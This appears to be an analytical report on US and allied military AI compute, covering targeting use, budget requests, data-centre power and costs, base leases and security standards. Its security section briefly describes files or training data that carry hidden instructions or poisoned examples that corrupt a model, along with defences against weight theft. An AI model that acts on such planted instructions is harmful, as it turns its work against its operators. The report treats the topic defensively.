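Edge devices still need large computers to improve their models. A unit records what its sensors saw, engineers retrain the model on those recordings at a central site, and the unit receives the new version. Army Recognition describes faster updates like these as one of Asgard's main benefits. The drones can operate for days without contact with the central site, but their models become less accurate as the enemy changes its equipment. So a small country that can't afford a large training centre can still run its own AI at the front, as long as an ally or company keeps supplying good models.

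### Evidence from Iran and Ukraine

Stanley made the strongest claim for military compute in his June court statement, calling the ability to field data facilities at massive scale "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production" (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). He cited as evidence that Maven, using a version of Grok, helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war.

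He made the statement to support the government's motion to dismiss a lawsuit against the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres near Memphis, so he had a reason to stress the value of large sites. His argument was about training future versions of Grok, not the compute that Maven used in the war, which by the estimate above would fit in a single tactical unit of up to 1 MW. The military also had alternatives to any one company's training site. Michael said in September that Maven had finished moving to other developers' models months earlier, and that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models.

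The target figures do not show that AI made the strikes more effective, because they only count what American forces hit and there is no comparable war without Maven. Aircraft, munitions and human review probably set the pace of the strikes, and more chips would have done little to speed those up. In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, it could have suggested 13,000 targets in 13 hours, but American forces took 38 days to strike that many. Some recommendations will be wrong or duplicates, and people have to check them.

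AI seems to have greatly reduced the staff needed for targeting. According to the same article, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of the 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this also means that the military once reached a similar output with very little AI compute. The faster process did not prevent errors either. On the first day of the war, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and reports blamed out-of-date intelligence, which faster chips would not have corrected.

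The evidence from Ukraine supports both sides. Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, so they benefited from American computing. But Stanley himself draws a different lesson from the war, in which Ukraine makes millions of drones a year. He told Congress that cheap mass and rapid iteration were becoming the defining characteristic of modern conflict. That takes factories, pilots, and engineers who respond quickly to Russian countermeasures, and most of the work doesn't need a large computing cluster.

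Ukraine also shows where compute could become essential. A senior French officer told Boursorama that there are 10 million data interceptions a minute on the Ukrainian front, which no staff could sort by hand. If a language model read them all at, say, 100 tokens each, the formula gives about 33,000 H100e, roughly twice what heavy use by the entire Pentagon would need. If a small program discarded 99% of them first, the language model would need only about 330 H100e, so an army with well-designed software can do the same job with far fewer chips.

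### Networks, data and software

Pentagon officials say they are short of compute. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, and in September Stanley said of AI demand, "We don't have the capacity." Both were promoting a plan that needs money from Congress, and neither gave an example of a military task that had failed for lack of chips. Their warnings are still consistent with the formula, because demand could rise very quickly once AI agents spread.

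Many users run into other limits before they run short of compute. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other programs or use it inside an email inbox, and more chips would not fix that. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although other staff have created many thousands with the platform's own tools, so access or training may be uneven.

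Licences limited Maven in a similar way. Until 1 October, the Marine Corps could give accounts only to certain commands and only on the secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month last summer. A new licence lets the entire service, including the reserves, apply for accounts on any network they are allowed to use. This should raise demand for compute, which a contract had been holding back.

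Old networks are another obstacle. Stanton said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, to its "potential peril". A secure data centre is of little use to a unit whose connection fails, and an AI agent with access to a poorly maintained network gives an attacker another way in.

Data also limits what AI can do. Stanley said the department was good at tactical uses but not yet at connecting its logistics data back through procurement to its suppliers. The department needs those links to plan for a war of 90 or 180 days. Munitions are part of that problem. According to Lackey, the White House's emergency request in June included $21 billion to replenish munitions stocks, about half of the Center for Strategic and International Studies' highest estimate of the war's cost. The request had no dedicated money for AI software.

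These obstacles limit most users of chatbots and planning tools before a shortage of chips does. Training on secret data is the exception, because the military can't do it at all without a secure cluster. Removing the obstacles would also make chips scarcer. If the Pentagon gave its 500,000 daily users agents as capable as those they can buy at home, and each person used even one million tokens a day, it would need about 11,600 H100e, some 25 times what Maven used on its busiest day. The secret and top-secret share of that work would have to run at sites that take years to build.

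## Power, land and money for a defence compute build-out

The Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for AI data centres in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. At recent prices, that would buy about 1.8 million H100e, or nearly 6% of the world's stock in mid-2026. Congress has approved none of it so far, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee does not expect the bill that would provide the money to pass. Data centres also need land and electricity, and arranging the electricity usually takes longer than buying the chips.

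### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,450 watts with its share of the server and network equipment. Cooling and electrical losses raise the draw from the grid to roughly 1.6 to 2.5 kilowatts, depending on climate and type of cooling. A GB200 GPU needs about 2.3 to 3.6 kilowatts but does as much computation as two and a half H100s.

A national centre of the smallest size in the Pentagon's plan, with 100 MW of computing equipment, would hold about 47,800 GB200 GPUs, or 121,000 H100e. If cooling and losses add 30%, the site would draw 130 MW and use 1.14 terawatt-hours in a year at full load. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $91 million a year.

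The chips and buildings for such a centre would cost about $3 billion, and a year's electricity only about 3% of that. A defence ministry can therefore afford to pay more for power to get it sooner, since delays in getting electricity matter more than its price.

### Grid connections, generators and waiting times

A utility asked for 130 MW must first study whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load. It then builds a substation and sometimes a new transmission line. The site also needs its own backup power, because a grid fault would otherwise stop every chip at once.

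Huawei's Horinger site has a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators for 170 MW of computers. In the same proportions, a national centre with 100 MW of computers would need a substation of about 180 MW and about 135 MW of generators. Some of Horinger's substation capacity is probably for later expansion, but the generators are about the right size to run the present computers and their cooling.

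Diesel generators can keep a site running through a storm or a short fault. At 130 MW they would burn roughly 800,000 litres of fuel a day, enough to fill more than 20 road tankers. A military site that had to run for weeks without the grid would need its own power plant and a secure fuel supply.

An on-site plant also has to be larger than the load. Five 30 MW gas turbines could supply 130 MW, but an operator would want seven, so that the site could keep running with one turbine under repair and another broken. Training loads are harder to supply because thousands of chips pause and restart together, which can swing demand by many megawatts within seconds. A large grid absorbs these swings more easily than a few turbines can.

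Waiting times vary widely with the method. European permits alone can take more than four years, and Stanley allows three to five years for new military infrastructure. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in four months, partly because it used the gas turbines that are now the subject of a lawsuit instead of waiting for a grid connection. A government could match that speed only if it accepted the pollution and legal risk, or already had turbines on order.

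### One request, three figures

News reports have put the Pentagon's request at $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion or $46 billion. The line items in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) show that the two smaller figures are parts of the largest.

| Part of the request | Who would spend it | Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Office of the Secretary | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
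| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Support for AI infrastructure | DISA | Operations and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

The AI Arsenal would pay to build secure data centres at several sites at the same time, and to buy the first GPUs and supercomputers for them. DISA, which runs the military's shared networks, would buy supporting equipment with its $4.2 billion. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* describes the agency's operations money as a way to close gaps in infrastructure. The uses it lists include overdue maintenance and upgrades to SCIFs, the facilities accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. Its figure for the operations money is $12.4 billion rather than $12.3 billion because it includes $85 million that DISA requested separately to repair buildings.

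The $4.2 billion is less than a tenth of the request, but Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* treats it as the price of all the infrastructure. The article is right that the programme has no earlier budget history, so Congress has no past costs or deliveries to judge it by.

The request is for "government-owned" infrastructure, but the department also wants to invest in some capacity that contractors would own and operate. It plans regional centres inside and outside the continental United States, next to the headquarters of the combatant commands, which direct operations in each part of the world. The overseas centres would depend on another country's land and often its grid. An official told DefenseScoop that the compute would support AI across the whole federal government, not only the armed forces.

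The department requested no separate construction money for these data centres. Its one-time request includes $407 million for defence-wide military construction, all of it for missile defence. The department would therefore have to pay for the buildings from its procurement and operations money, leaving less for chips.

The $46 billion AI request is almost as large as the one-time request for munitions ($47 billion) and somewhat smaller than the one for drones ($53.6 billion). The department argues that one large programme would increase the government's buying power. The increase would be modest, because Nvidia has much bigger customers and the whole request equals about 5.5% of the $840 billion that Americans spend on data centres and their equipment each year.

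### What Congress did with the request

All $46 billion depends on a bill that Congress has not passed. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides the Pentagon's request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress approves every year, and $350 billion of mandatory money. The administration wanted Congress to approve the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk, Republicans used reconciliation in the previous budget cycle for about $150 billion of defence spending.

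The Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) shows no regular funding for the AI Arsenal, and the $4.2 billion DISA line has none either. Lawmakers approved the regular request unchanged, so that approval funded neither programme.

MeriTalk's *House unveils $1.15 trillion defense bill for fiscal 2027* reports that the House Armed Services Committee left the $350 billion out of its policy bill, which authorises programmes that a separate spending bill funds. The House Appropriations Committee approved the spending bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary* notes that the bill's total of $1,072 billion equals the administration's regular request. House appropriators gave DISA all the regular money it had requested and an extra $39.2 million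 for research, but not the money for AI infrastructure.

The Senate committee released its version in November, about seven weeks into the fiscal year. It moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. In a summary of the bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, its Republican majority gives the main uses:

- $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts
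- $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system
- $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter
- $3 billion for the office that runs the drone programme, and $2 billion for defences against drones

These sums total $60.7 billion. If they all came from the one-time request, about $8 billion is left for everything else. If the drone money came from somewhere else, about $13 billion is left, still less than a third of the $46 billion AI request. The Senate version therefore cannot contain the full AI request. It probably contains little or none of it, since MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention AI infrastructure among the items that moved.

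Senators would also have had to take any money for data centres from something else. Their total is $25 million below the administration's regular request, although they added about $92 billion for their own priorities. They must have cut or postponed a similar amount elsewhere, partly by paying for several warships in instalments.

The remaining route is reconciliation, and its prospects are poor. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". He thought a smaller one might pass if it addressed the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Replacing missiles is likely to take priority over data centres that would open years from now.

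### Whether one-time money suits data centres

The Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it the flexibility to make large one-time investments. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated" and said that purchases the military makes every year belong in the annual budget. Democrats on the committee objected to the overall cost. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the defence subcommittee, says in Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026) that more than a trillion dollars for defence will not keep Americans safe if it comes at the expense of education and diplomacy.

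The Senate Appropriations Committee makes the most detailed case against one-time money in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its last reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. When Congress misses its deadline and extends the old budget for a few months, the extension does not cover programmes that depend on reconciliation. The committee also argues that companies invest in new production when they expect steady orders, which a single payment does not give them.

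That objection applies less to data centres than to missiles. Nobody needs to build a new factory for the Pentagon's GPUs, since Nvidia already sells millions a year to other customers. Buildings, substations and grid connections do have one-time costs, and they last for decades.

Chips are usually too old for frontier training after about four years, and the Pentagon's regular budget shows no plan to replace them. The budget line that would hold the AI Arsenal is forecast to receive about $1.2 billion in total for 2028 to 2031, which also has to cover every other programme in the line. Without more money later, the military's data centres would be full of old chips by the early 2030s.

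A better arrangement might use one-time money for the buildings and power, and the annual budget for chips. It would also let the department wait to choose its chips until the buildings were nearly ready.

### How much compute $46 billion would buy

xAI's Colossus offers a starting point for converting money into chips. In early 2025 it had 200,000 chips, worth about 200,000 H100e, and drew about 300 MW. The chips and servers cost about $7 billion. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment add about $10 billion per gigawatt as a rule of thumb, or $3 billion for a site of this size. The total is $10 billion, or $50,000 per H100e:

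- $46 billion ÷ $50,000 = 920,000 H100e
- 920,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = about 1.4 GW
- 920,000 ÷ 20 million = 4.6% of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026

Newer chips have made compute much cheaper. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case cost $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 per H100e, half what Colossus's hardware cost per H100e. GB200 systems also need less power, about 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, which lowers the building cost to about $8,300 per H100e. Hardware and building together then cost about $26,000 per H100e.

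| Case | Cost per H100e | H100e | Power for computing equipment | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $46 billion at Colossus's costs | $50,000 | 920,000 | 1.4 GW | 4.6% of 20 million |
| All $46 billion at recent prices | $26,000 | 1.77 million | 1.5 GW | 5.7% of 31 million (mid-2026) |
| Only the $33.7 billion of procurement money, at recent prices | $26,000 | 1.3 million | 1.1 GW | 4.2% of 31 million |

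The last row is the most realistic, because the department wants the $12.3 billion of operations money for maintenance and upgrades as well as for AI systems. Even its estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out the extra cost of hardening the sites and its $17,700 price comes from servers sold before memory prices rose in 2026. If the full cost per H100e were 50% higher, the procurement money would buy about 860,000 H100e.

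These totals are still large compared with the military's present needs. Even 860,000 H100e is about 50 times what the department would need if all its staff used AI heavily, though agents could use much of that capacity.

But the share of world compute would shrink quickly. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 1.77 million H100e would fall from 5.7% of it in mid-2026 to 2.2% in mid-2027 and 0.3% in mid-2029. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the share in mid-2029 would still be 0.7%. The department could not have the chips running much before then. If Congress approved the money in early 2027 and the sites took three years to build, the first would open in 2030.

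Waiting to buy the chips would reduce the decline, since each generation gives more compute per dollar. The decline would still happen, because other buyers would get the same prices and keep spending every year.

The sites would need about 1.9 GW of power: 1.5 GW for computing equipment, plus 30% for cooling and losses. At full load and $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Replacing the servers every four years at recent prices would add nearly $8 billion a year, more than six times as much.

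### Leasing land on military bases

The Army and Air Force can get data centres without paying for them directly by leasing base land to private developers. *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases*, from the openly partisan outlet Conservative Free Press, gives the fullest description of the terms. The leases last 50 years. Developers design, finance, build, own and maintain the data centres, and eventually demolish them. They can sell compute to commercial customers but must reserve a share for the Army, which accepts it instead of cash rent.

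The Army's most advanced data centre projects are with Carlyle and CyrusOne. Carlyle plans to open one on 1,384 acres (560 hectares) at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2027, and CyrusOne plans to open one on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, in 2029. Both agreements were still conditional in July, according to the XYZ.pl report *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli*. The Army has also named Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina as sites, and the Air Force is offering more than 3,000 acres across five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia.

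Companies seem interested in working with the Army. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that a call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals, although the call covered more than data centres.

How much compute the military would get is unclear and depends on how the two sides value the land. Federal law generally requires rent, in cash or in kind, to be at least the market value of the lease. If the Fort Bliss land is worth $10,000 an acre per year, a high figure for desert, the rent would be about $14 million a year. At $2.50 an hour per H100e, that pays for only about 630 of them for a year. They would cover Maven's busiest day in the war with Iran but would be a tiny part of a large site's compute.

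The Army could ask for much more, because guarded land with a route to a power supply is worth far more to a developer than ordinary desert. A site with 400 MW of computing equipment running GB200s would hold about 480,000 H100e, so even a 1% share would be about 4,800. Whatever amount it seeks, the Army would do better to ask for a percentage of the site's capacity than a fixed number of chips. A 50-year lease is long enough for a dozen generations of chips, and a percentage would give the Army more computing power as the developer replaces its equipment.

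Unless the developer also builds separate, accredited rooms for the military share, the Army will get only unclassified compute, which it can already rent from cloud companies.

### Objections to the leases

Electricity and water are the main concerns. XYZ.pl cites local media reports that the Fort Bliss data centre alone could need more electricity than about 460,000 customers combined. If those customers were all average American households, the site would draw more than 550 MW. The Army says developers will arrange their own power and water at no upfront cost to taxpayers, but some members of Congress doubt it. Conservative Free Press reports that officials chose the bases partly for their strong power connections, which suggests at least some developers expect to use the grid.

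Solar panels on the leased land alone would struggle to meet the demand. A site that needs 130 MW around the clock would need about 520 MW of panels even in a sunny region, as well as batteries. At about six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 3,100 acres, more than twice the area of the Fort Bliss plot. Gas turbines or a large grid connection are more likely, and both can affect people outside the base through air pollution or higher electricity bills.

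John Garamendi, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, proposed requiring the Pentagon to study each project before signing an agreement. The studies would cover energy and water use, security, noise, light pollution and supply chain resilience. The administration and some Republicans replied that the Pentagon already considers the effects on its bases and that more procedures would slow the United States in its competition with China.

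Some Republicans want more scrutiny too. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defence spending subcommittee, argued that residents have a right to expect Congress to assess the load on power and water before construction starts. Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House spending bill now requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases. Most proposals in Congress call for reports and analyses and would not stop construction.

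Six months of study would matter a good deal to a site due to open in 2027 and much less to one due in 2029. The study could also save time, because a developer that discovers halfway through construction that the local grid cannot supply the site would lose far more than six months.

### Plans in other countries

No other Western government has proposed anything close to $46 billion for military compute. Most other Western plans mix civilian and defence uses, and governments announce them in units that are hard to compare. The table converts them into megawatts of computing equipment where possible, assuming GB200s for planned sites and a full cost of $26,000 per H100e.

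| Place | Operating | Announced or proposed | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Companies buy cloud time with subsidies | 500 MW for Canadian AI companies | C$2 billion over five years for compute, with no method yet chosen for the 500 MW |
| Australia | 27 petaFLOP/s fastest supercomputer on the Top500 test | A sovereign computing zone, ready in about ten years, which is a think-tank proposal | None committed to the zone |
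| United Kingdom | 21 exaFLOP/s of public AI compute in 2025, under 20 MW | 420 exaFLOP/s of public compute (90–175 MW) and at least 6 GW of AI capacity nationwide, both by 2030 | More than £1 billion for the public machines |
| France | Asgard, a classified military system since September 2025, with a secret capacity | Arcadia command system, starting at the end of 2027 | Cost of Asgard not public |
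| European Union | Shared EuroHPC supercomputers | AI gigafactories, about 0.7 GW if the money went entirely on chips and buildings | About €7 billion for EuroHPC in 2021–2027 and €20 billion for gigafactories |

Governments' compute budgets often do not match their power targets. At recent prices, 500 MW of computing equipment in Canada would cost about US$16 billion, or C$22 billion at 72 US cents per Canadian dollar. That is 11 times the budget of the country's five-year compute strategy. Ottawa could still reach its target through the contracts or loan guarantees it is considering, which would let it influence who gets the compute without owning the equipment.

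Henningsmoen's plan for a Canadian military reserve would cost C$708 million a year. On the same assumptions, that would buy about 20,000 H100e a year, which would need about 16 MW. After five years, the reserve would have about 100,000 H100e, but its oldest chips would be older than those leading developers use for frontier training. It could serve the whole Canadian military with chatbots and planning tools. It could not compete with the largest commercial training sites, but the proposal does not require it to.

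Britain's public target is easier to afford than it first looks. The target is 212,000 H100e at ordinary 8-bit speeds, but only about 106,000 if the government used the doubled speeds that chipmakers often quote, which count a mode that skips multiplications by zero. At recent prices, it would cost between $2.8 billion and $5.5 billion, or about £2.1 billion to £4.1 billion at $1.33 to the pound. More than £1 billion could therefore be enough if the 106,000 figure is right and the price of compute halves again before 2030. The nationwide target of 6 GW is different because private companies would have to build nearly all of it.

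The European Union's €20 billion is the largest sum after the American request. At $1.15 to the euro, it would buy about 880,000 H100e, or nearly 3% of the world stock in mid-2026. The Union would have to divide them among several sites and many users, and no country's armed forces would automatically have access to a shared civilian facility. The proposed 180-day permit deadline could help the sites open sooner, but it would not shorten the wait for a new transmission line.

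Private projects are moving faster than any of these public plans. If the Sines campus in Portugal reached its planned 470,000 H100e by late 2027, it would need about 390 MW, more than twice the power needed for Britain's entire public target for 2030. Portugal has announced no comparable military programme, and its government would have to negotiate for any share of the campus, much as the US Army is doing at Fort Bliss.

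France is the exception on timing, because the ministry launched Asgard the year after it awarded the contract. It put one system on an existing military site, so it did not have to find new land or build several data centres at once. It probably gave up scale for that speed. One machine can train specialised models, but if the French forces start using AI agents in large numbers, the ministry will have to find land, substations and turbines, as other countries do.

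## Protecting data centres that run sensitive military work

Secure construction probably adds only a few per cent to the cost of a military AI data centre, because the chips cost far more than the rooms around them. Delays matter more than the added cost. Staff wait about seven months on average for a top-secret clearance, and chipmakers need years to add some of the features that the strictest security standard requires. These measures protect secrets but do little against drones and missiles. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's cloud regions in the Gulf, and neither had recovered by mid-November.

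### Accredited buildings

SCIFs, the American facilities for the most sensitive intelligence, must meet ICD 705, a set of rules that guard against break-ins, eavesdropping and stray electromagnetic signals, which a nearby spy could use to work out what a computer is processing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, summarises the rules. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one unbroken barrier. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and every device must connect by cable instead of wirelessly. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. Servers that run day and night probably count as material in the open, so a remote data centre would need guards on site.

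Large SCIFs cost about $500 a square foot, and small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000, according to the consultancy Plante Moran's guide *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026). The smallest national centre in the Pentagon's plan would hold about 660 racks of GB200s. If each rack took up 100 square feet, including aisles and cooling, the secure hall would cover 66,000 square feet and cost $33 million to $66 million, or 1–2% of the roughly $3 billion for the chips and buildings. A hall full of heavy, liquid-cooled racks could cost several times as much as a secure office, but five times the higher figure would still be only 11% of that $3 billion.

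Accreditation also takes time. An official from the agency that will use the building reviews the design, inspects the site and has it tested, and nobody can process secret data there until the official approves it. The rules can change during a long project too. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes an overhaul of ICD 705 that adds radio-frequency shielding. Contractors had planned upgrades to older SCIFs around a 2028 timeline, but according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, a May 2026 government memo withdrew the requirement for formal upgrade plans. Owners still have to expect stricter rules, but no longer have a clear date for them.

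Converting an existing secure building is often impractical because AI chips need so much power. When the US Department of Energy planned an interim classified data centre, its *CX-034617* (2025) noted that the site's existing data centres lacked the electricity, cooling and space for expected growth.

Impact Levels 6 and 7 apply to the cloud service as well as the room. A Level 6 service must run in a dedicated environment, on classified networks only, with cleared staff. Commercial companies can meet this standard. Google executive Palmer (2025) announced that a version of the company's cloud with no outside connection had received Level 6 authorisation and already had accreditation for top-secret work.

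### Separation from public networks

A secure site has an air gap, meaning no cable or radio link connects it to the internet. This protects it from hackers who could otherwise attack from anywhere. The danger from such attacks has grown. In *Decades of delayed maintenance*, Lieutenant General Stanton says the number of newly discovered flaws that defenders have had no time to fix has risen tenfold.

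Military sites still have to exchange data. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending it through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. They do not know whether this would protect data sent over long distances from a leading intelligence service.

Files that staff bring in are another risk, because a document or training dataset can contain hidden instructions or examples that corrupt a model. The draft standard therefore requires all outside data to go through a separate staging area, where software screens it and people review anything suspicious. This delays each update, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection methods are not good enough against skilled attackers.

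### Cleared staff

Vetting guards against spies and disgruntled employees, who can bypass an air gap because they work inside it. In *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reports that agencies took an average of 206 days to process initial top-secret clearances in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The average covers only the fastest 90% of cases, and it has grown since 2022. The Pentagon expected a new computer system for background checks to be ready in 2019 but now hopes to finish it in 2027. It has spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones.

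Security clearances for staff could delay a new site even if the chips and electricity are ready. A sensible operator would start vetting staff during construction, but would have to pay some of them for months before they could start work.

Thiergart and colleagues want at least two fully cleared people in the secure area at all times. This takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. Ten small sites would need ten such teams. For companies that cannot use government clearances, the draft standard proposes five levels of private vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that private checks can be thorough enough.

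### Checks on hardware suppliers

An enemy could tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre, or sell the operator counterfeit parts. The draft standard calls for physical inspection, tests for counterfeits and a list of approved manufacturers. It also recommends buying from several suppliers where possible, but this would help little with AI chips, since TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones.

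Current chips also lack some of the protections that the standard requires. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the features that isolate a model's memory and check the code running on the chip depend partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, so an attacker who broke into that area could expose the model. Manufacturers' commercial security designs also do not cover physical attacks on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the missing protections take years to develop, so a military buyer who wants them in 2030 has to influence chip designs now. The first chips in any centre that opens sooner will probably lack them.

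### Model weights and RAND's five levels

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attacker that a site could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
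| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

An SL5 attack could involve about 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Level 6 accreditation is not enough to stop such an attack, so Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on the Level 6 controls.

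No public measurement shows which security level commercial sites have reached. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, which would leave them two or three levels short of SL5, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also concludes that current best practice does not reach SL5. Both judgments come from people campaigning for SL5, but better evidence is unlikely to appear soon because laboratories have little reason to publish their weaknesses.

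The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

One proposed defence is to physically limit how much data can leave the part of the site that holds the weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 8-bit numbers takes up one terabyte. Maven processed about 20 billion tokens on its busiest day in the war with Iran. At four bytes per token, they would all have fitted through a link of about 7.4 megabits per second. A thief using the whole link would need more than 12 days to copy the model, which gives the operator time to notice. A busier service would need a faster link, which would also let a thief copy the model sooner, so this protection works best at sites that send out little text, such as training centres.

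A classified network protects only the copy of a model that is inside it. The models the Pentagon gets from OpenAI or Google are also in those companies' own data centres, and a foreign intelligence service would probably try to steal them there, where it is easier. Military-grade protection is therefore most useful for models that the armed forces have trained or tuned on secret data. France's military chatbot needs less of it because it runs on open-weight models.

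### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions, each with several "availability zones", which are separate sites that can take over from each other after a fire or power cut. Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone exploded near a building in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places water from the firefighting systems caused more damage.

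AWS took about 18 hours from its first notice about Bahrain to explain publicly what had happened. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of the company's notices, records that on the morning of 2 March AWS expected the Bahrain repairs to take "many hours". By the afternoon the estimate was at least a day. Shortly after midnight AWS said drones had caused the damage and warned that recovery would be prolonged.

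A second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April, AWS said repairs in the UAE would take several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted services there. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* still showed a major outage in both regions in mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strikes. Pingoru, which copies the same notices, misleadingly lists the Bahrain incident as resolved after 50 days.

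The outage affected banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. GDN Online's *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down, although the bank did not directly blame AWS. The US armed forces used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they do not yet show that losing them would slow a military campaign.

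They also showed the limits of ordinary cloud backups. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that recovery plans designed for the loss of one zone failed when two of the three UAE zones were lost at once. Most customers recovered by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain lost it.

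An armed force would find it harder than a bank to move its work to another data centre after an attack. A bank can restart in Frankfurt or Mumbai if the law allows, but a top-secret system can move only to another accredited site with spare chips and cleared staff. The backup site must therefore exist before the attack and be well beyond the reach of the same missiles.

### Access to compute under attack

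A data centre can also become useless without any damage if its users lose the connection. In *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kaluderovic (2026) argues that victory will depend on which side can keep computing, coordinating and adapting while the enemy jams its signals and attacks its networks, rather than on which side has the most servers in total.

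Her argument starts with Ukraine, which by mid-2022 had moved more than ten petabytes of government data abroad to Western clouds, so Russian missiles could no longer destroy the only copies of essential records. But the move made the country dependent on its links to those clouds. One high-definition drone video takes about 10 megabits per second, and a Starlink satellite terminal can send 10 to 30, enough for one to three videos. Raw video from 1,000 drones would need 10 gigabits per second, but if computers near the front reduced it to targeting data, 100 megabits per second could be enough.

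She recommends four layers of compute:

- Large clouds in allied countries would train models and analyse long-term intelligence.
- Protected data centres inside Ukraine would handle planning and command.
- Rugged servers with brigades and battalions would coordinate drones when the other links failed.
- Small processors on the drones would recognise targets and avoid obstacles with no connection at all.

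The strongest evidence for her view is a new type of Ukrainian interceptor drone. Once its processor locks onto a Russian drone, the interceptor cuts its own radio link, so there is no link left to jam. The navigation module costs less than a smartphone. The article's central example, in which Russian jamming stops 800 Ukrainian drones from adapting during an attack, is hypothetical.

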